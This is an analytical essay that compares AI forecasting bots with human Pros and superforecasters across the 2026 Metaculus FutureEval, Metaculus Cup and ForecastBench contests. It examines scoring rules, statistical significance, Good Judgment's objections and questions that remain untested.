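In spring 2026, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split this uneven would happen about once in 100 tournaments. Yet the average scores were nearly level, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

Counting wins would therefore have given the Pros a clear victory, but it is a bad rule because it can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one team forecasts 90% while the other forecasts 95%. The overconfident team wins whenever the event happens, which is nine times out of ten, even though its expected logarithmic score is worse. The Pros' 64% win rate could mean that they were usually a little better and occasionally badly wrong, or that they were slightly too confident throughout.

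The result also varied by question type, with the bots trailing by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions but leading by 3.47 on numeric ones. These figures are unreliable because each comes from only 9 to 63 questions. Still, they differ from each other by more than the overall gap, so a different mix of question types could have changed the winner.

Technique can also raise scores on numeric questions without any foresight. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, some bots gained by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people couldn't easily do by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes the advantage. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst errors. That probably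 helps weak bots more than the ten bots on the team.

### Teams and individuals

A separate ranking of individual forecasters makes the Pros look stronger. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, according to Wilson, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

This ranking adds up scores, so a bot called Preseen-Chestnut, which answered only 71 of the 99 questions, came 15th in spring. Its average of 23.2 points was higher than those of six Pros. The finding that nine Pros beat every bot therefore depends on using totals. The bot's average is very uncertain, though, with an interval from 11 to 35.

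Combining forecasts helped the bots, but the choice of bots mattered. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, well below the team's −1.25. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The "AI" reported to have tied with the Pros is therefore the median of ten selected systems, and a person who uses only one of them should expect somewhat worse forecasts.

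### The parity claim on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, citing several systems that had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, Cassi's, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has one language model combine the forecasts of several others. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

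A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because it can also result from having too few questions. In Q4 2024, FutureEval's bots trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, but the interval just included zero, so the same test would have counted them as equal. The bots then lost clearly in both of the next two seasons.

The institute cautions that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also warns that the results could change as more questions resolve. Because the confidence intervals overlap so much, the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

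Some later accounts drop that distinction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. "Equal" is a fair reading of the ForecastBench results, but "beat" is a stronger claim than the institute made.

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. In October, Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. No results appear to have come out by early December, so the July claim still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

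### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters to clients, responded within weeks in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial reason to dispute the claim, but its main factual points are correct, and the institute concedes the most important one.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have had two years to improve since then. The superforecasters also mostly worked alone and updated their forecasts little. Good Judgment said in an earlier post that an average of about eight people forecast each question. Even its most basic client projects use at least 16, who work in teams and revise their forecasts.

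People and AI systems also answered under different conditions. According to Karger and colleagues, people had about ten days to answer 200 questions, while AI systems had 24 hours to answer 1,000. A person who finished early would have missed the latest news, though people had far more time to think about each question.

No current AI system has answered the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment also objects to the kind of question used. It argues that answering "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", one of the institute's examples of a market question, is a matter of looking up climate data.

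Good Judgment says nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. The copier line that Dominus published a month later doesn't settle the question. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price, but no entry demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for testing 527 entries. Cassi could therefore have earned its score by relying mainly on market prices.

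Good Judgment cites the US interest-rate decision of September 2025 as evidence of human judgement. Its superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and rates were cut. If the market's estimate was 92%, its Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than the superforecasters'. One correct forecast at 100% can't show whether the forecasters had better insight than the market or were just more confident.

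The post also says Metaculus's Pros lead AI "by a large margin". That was true of the comparisons published by July, but the spring results, published in September, showed a gap of 1.25.

### The three contests side by side

| | Metaculus Cup | FutureEval | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment scored | The whole time a question is open | Closing | One due date for each question set |
| Reference | All other entrants | A team of ten Pros | Market price or estimated difficulty, then the superforecasters' adjusted score |
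| Missing forecasts | Zero points | Left out of the team forecast | Counted as 50%, with 95% coverage required |
| Shared questions | Entrants choose from the same list | All of them (99 in spring 2026) | None between current AI systems and the superforecasters |
| Result in 2026 | AI first and second | Bots behind by 1.25, then 0.26 | Top AI system statistically level, p = 0.41 |

FutureEval has the fairest design for measuring foresight. Humans and bots answer the same questions, their forecasts are scored as of the same moment, and Metaculus picks the bots without looking at their results on those questions. But its human benchmark may not be the strongest available. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment stresses that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work through a team process. None of the three contests scored Pros and superforecasters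 on the same questions, so nobody knows which group forecasts better.

### What the rules can explain

The scoring rules could explain why AI won the Cup but only tied in FutureEval. Unlike FutureEval, the Cup rewards updating forecasts over weeks and answering every question, the two things a bot does with the least effort.

Individual systems show the same contrast. Cassi averaged 17.4 points on the shared spring questions and Mantic 12.9, below all ten Pros. In the Cup's August standings, only two people were ahead of them. But developers can improve their bots between seasons, and the Cup's entrants are mostly amateurs, while the Pros are a selected group. Either difference could produce the contrast even if updating had no effect.

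Metaculus shares data with researchers, so they should be able to rescore the Cup to help separate these explanations. They could score only the forecasts in place at a few fixed moments, on questions that the leading people and bots had all answered. This would remove the advantages of wider coverage. They could then compare the bots' lead soon after a question opened with their lead weeks later to see how much came from updating.

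Good Judgment's proposed remedy is a new contest with continuous forecasting, regular updates, teamwork and several types of question. Apart from the teamwork, this format is closer to the Cup than to ForecastBench, and AI has done best in the Cup.

The choice of benchmark also affects when AI seems likely to catch up. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research up to May, extended past trends in a straight line. On those trends, AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and the Pros on FutureEval in about June 2027. The FutureEval trend follows simple bots that use a single prompt, whereas the bots that nearly tied with the Pros in 2026 were the best that outside developers could build.

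### What is probably noise

The order of the leading entrants in the Cup means little. On 20 August, laertes was 40 points ahead of the best person. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot in another Metaculus tournament that lost 80 points, twice that lead, on one question because it confused its units. The spring Cup had only about 50 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and people came first and second, with Preseen third. With so few questions, the best bot's rise from third place to first could easily be luck. The presence of five bots in the top ten in August is better evidence of AI's strength than who came first, although bots that use similar models may succeed or fail together.

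The Cup can't yet confirm the result either, because the next edition runs until 1 January 2027.

On FutureEval, the change from −1.25 to −0.26 has a p-value of 0.784, so it is not evidence of further progress. But the improvement of nearly 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to plausibly be luck, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The scoring rule was the same in both seasons, and the bots improved on all three types of question. Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for the season in between, so it isn't clear whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

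The ranking of AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench also changes easily. Harford gives the superforecasters a Brier Index of 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. A week later, Eclibra gives AI 68.9 and the superforecasters 68.5. Harford's gap is about 0.0006 on the Brier score, and under Foresight Arena's assumptions, detecting a gap that small would take more than 300,000 predictions.

Early results on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, are even less stable. Four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. In July, the institute counted 17 entries above them. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many, but it probably helped the highest of them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment reports that superforecasters had raised this concern about luck, since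 AI developers get many attempts against one fixed human score.

### What no contest tested

None of the contests tested current AI systems on the same questions as a team of superforecasters who could discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment says it has invited the leading AI companies to such a contest and has had no response.

The contests also don't compare AI with unaided people, because many skilled forecasters now use language models for research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24–28%. A tie between bots and Pros may therefore be a tie between AI and people using AI. Measuring how much the people add would require scoring the same AI system with and without a human forecaster.

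Long-range forecasting is also mostly untested. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved by May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but it can't score those forecasts until the questions resolve.

Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a recession would change if a government raised tariffs. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and a new test is under way.

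A forecast of whether the tariffs would cause the recession is even harder to score, because only one version of events happens. The institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. However, success in a game may not carry over to real policy.

Comparing AI with people can't reveal the errors they share. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As one example, Alexander cites their summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. If both sides give 5% to an event that then happens, each gets a Brier score of 0.90, but their head-to-head score is zero.
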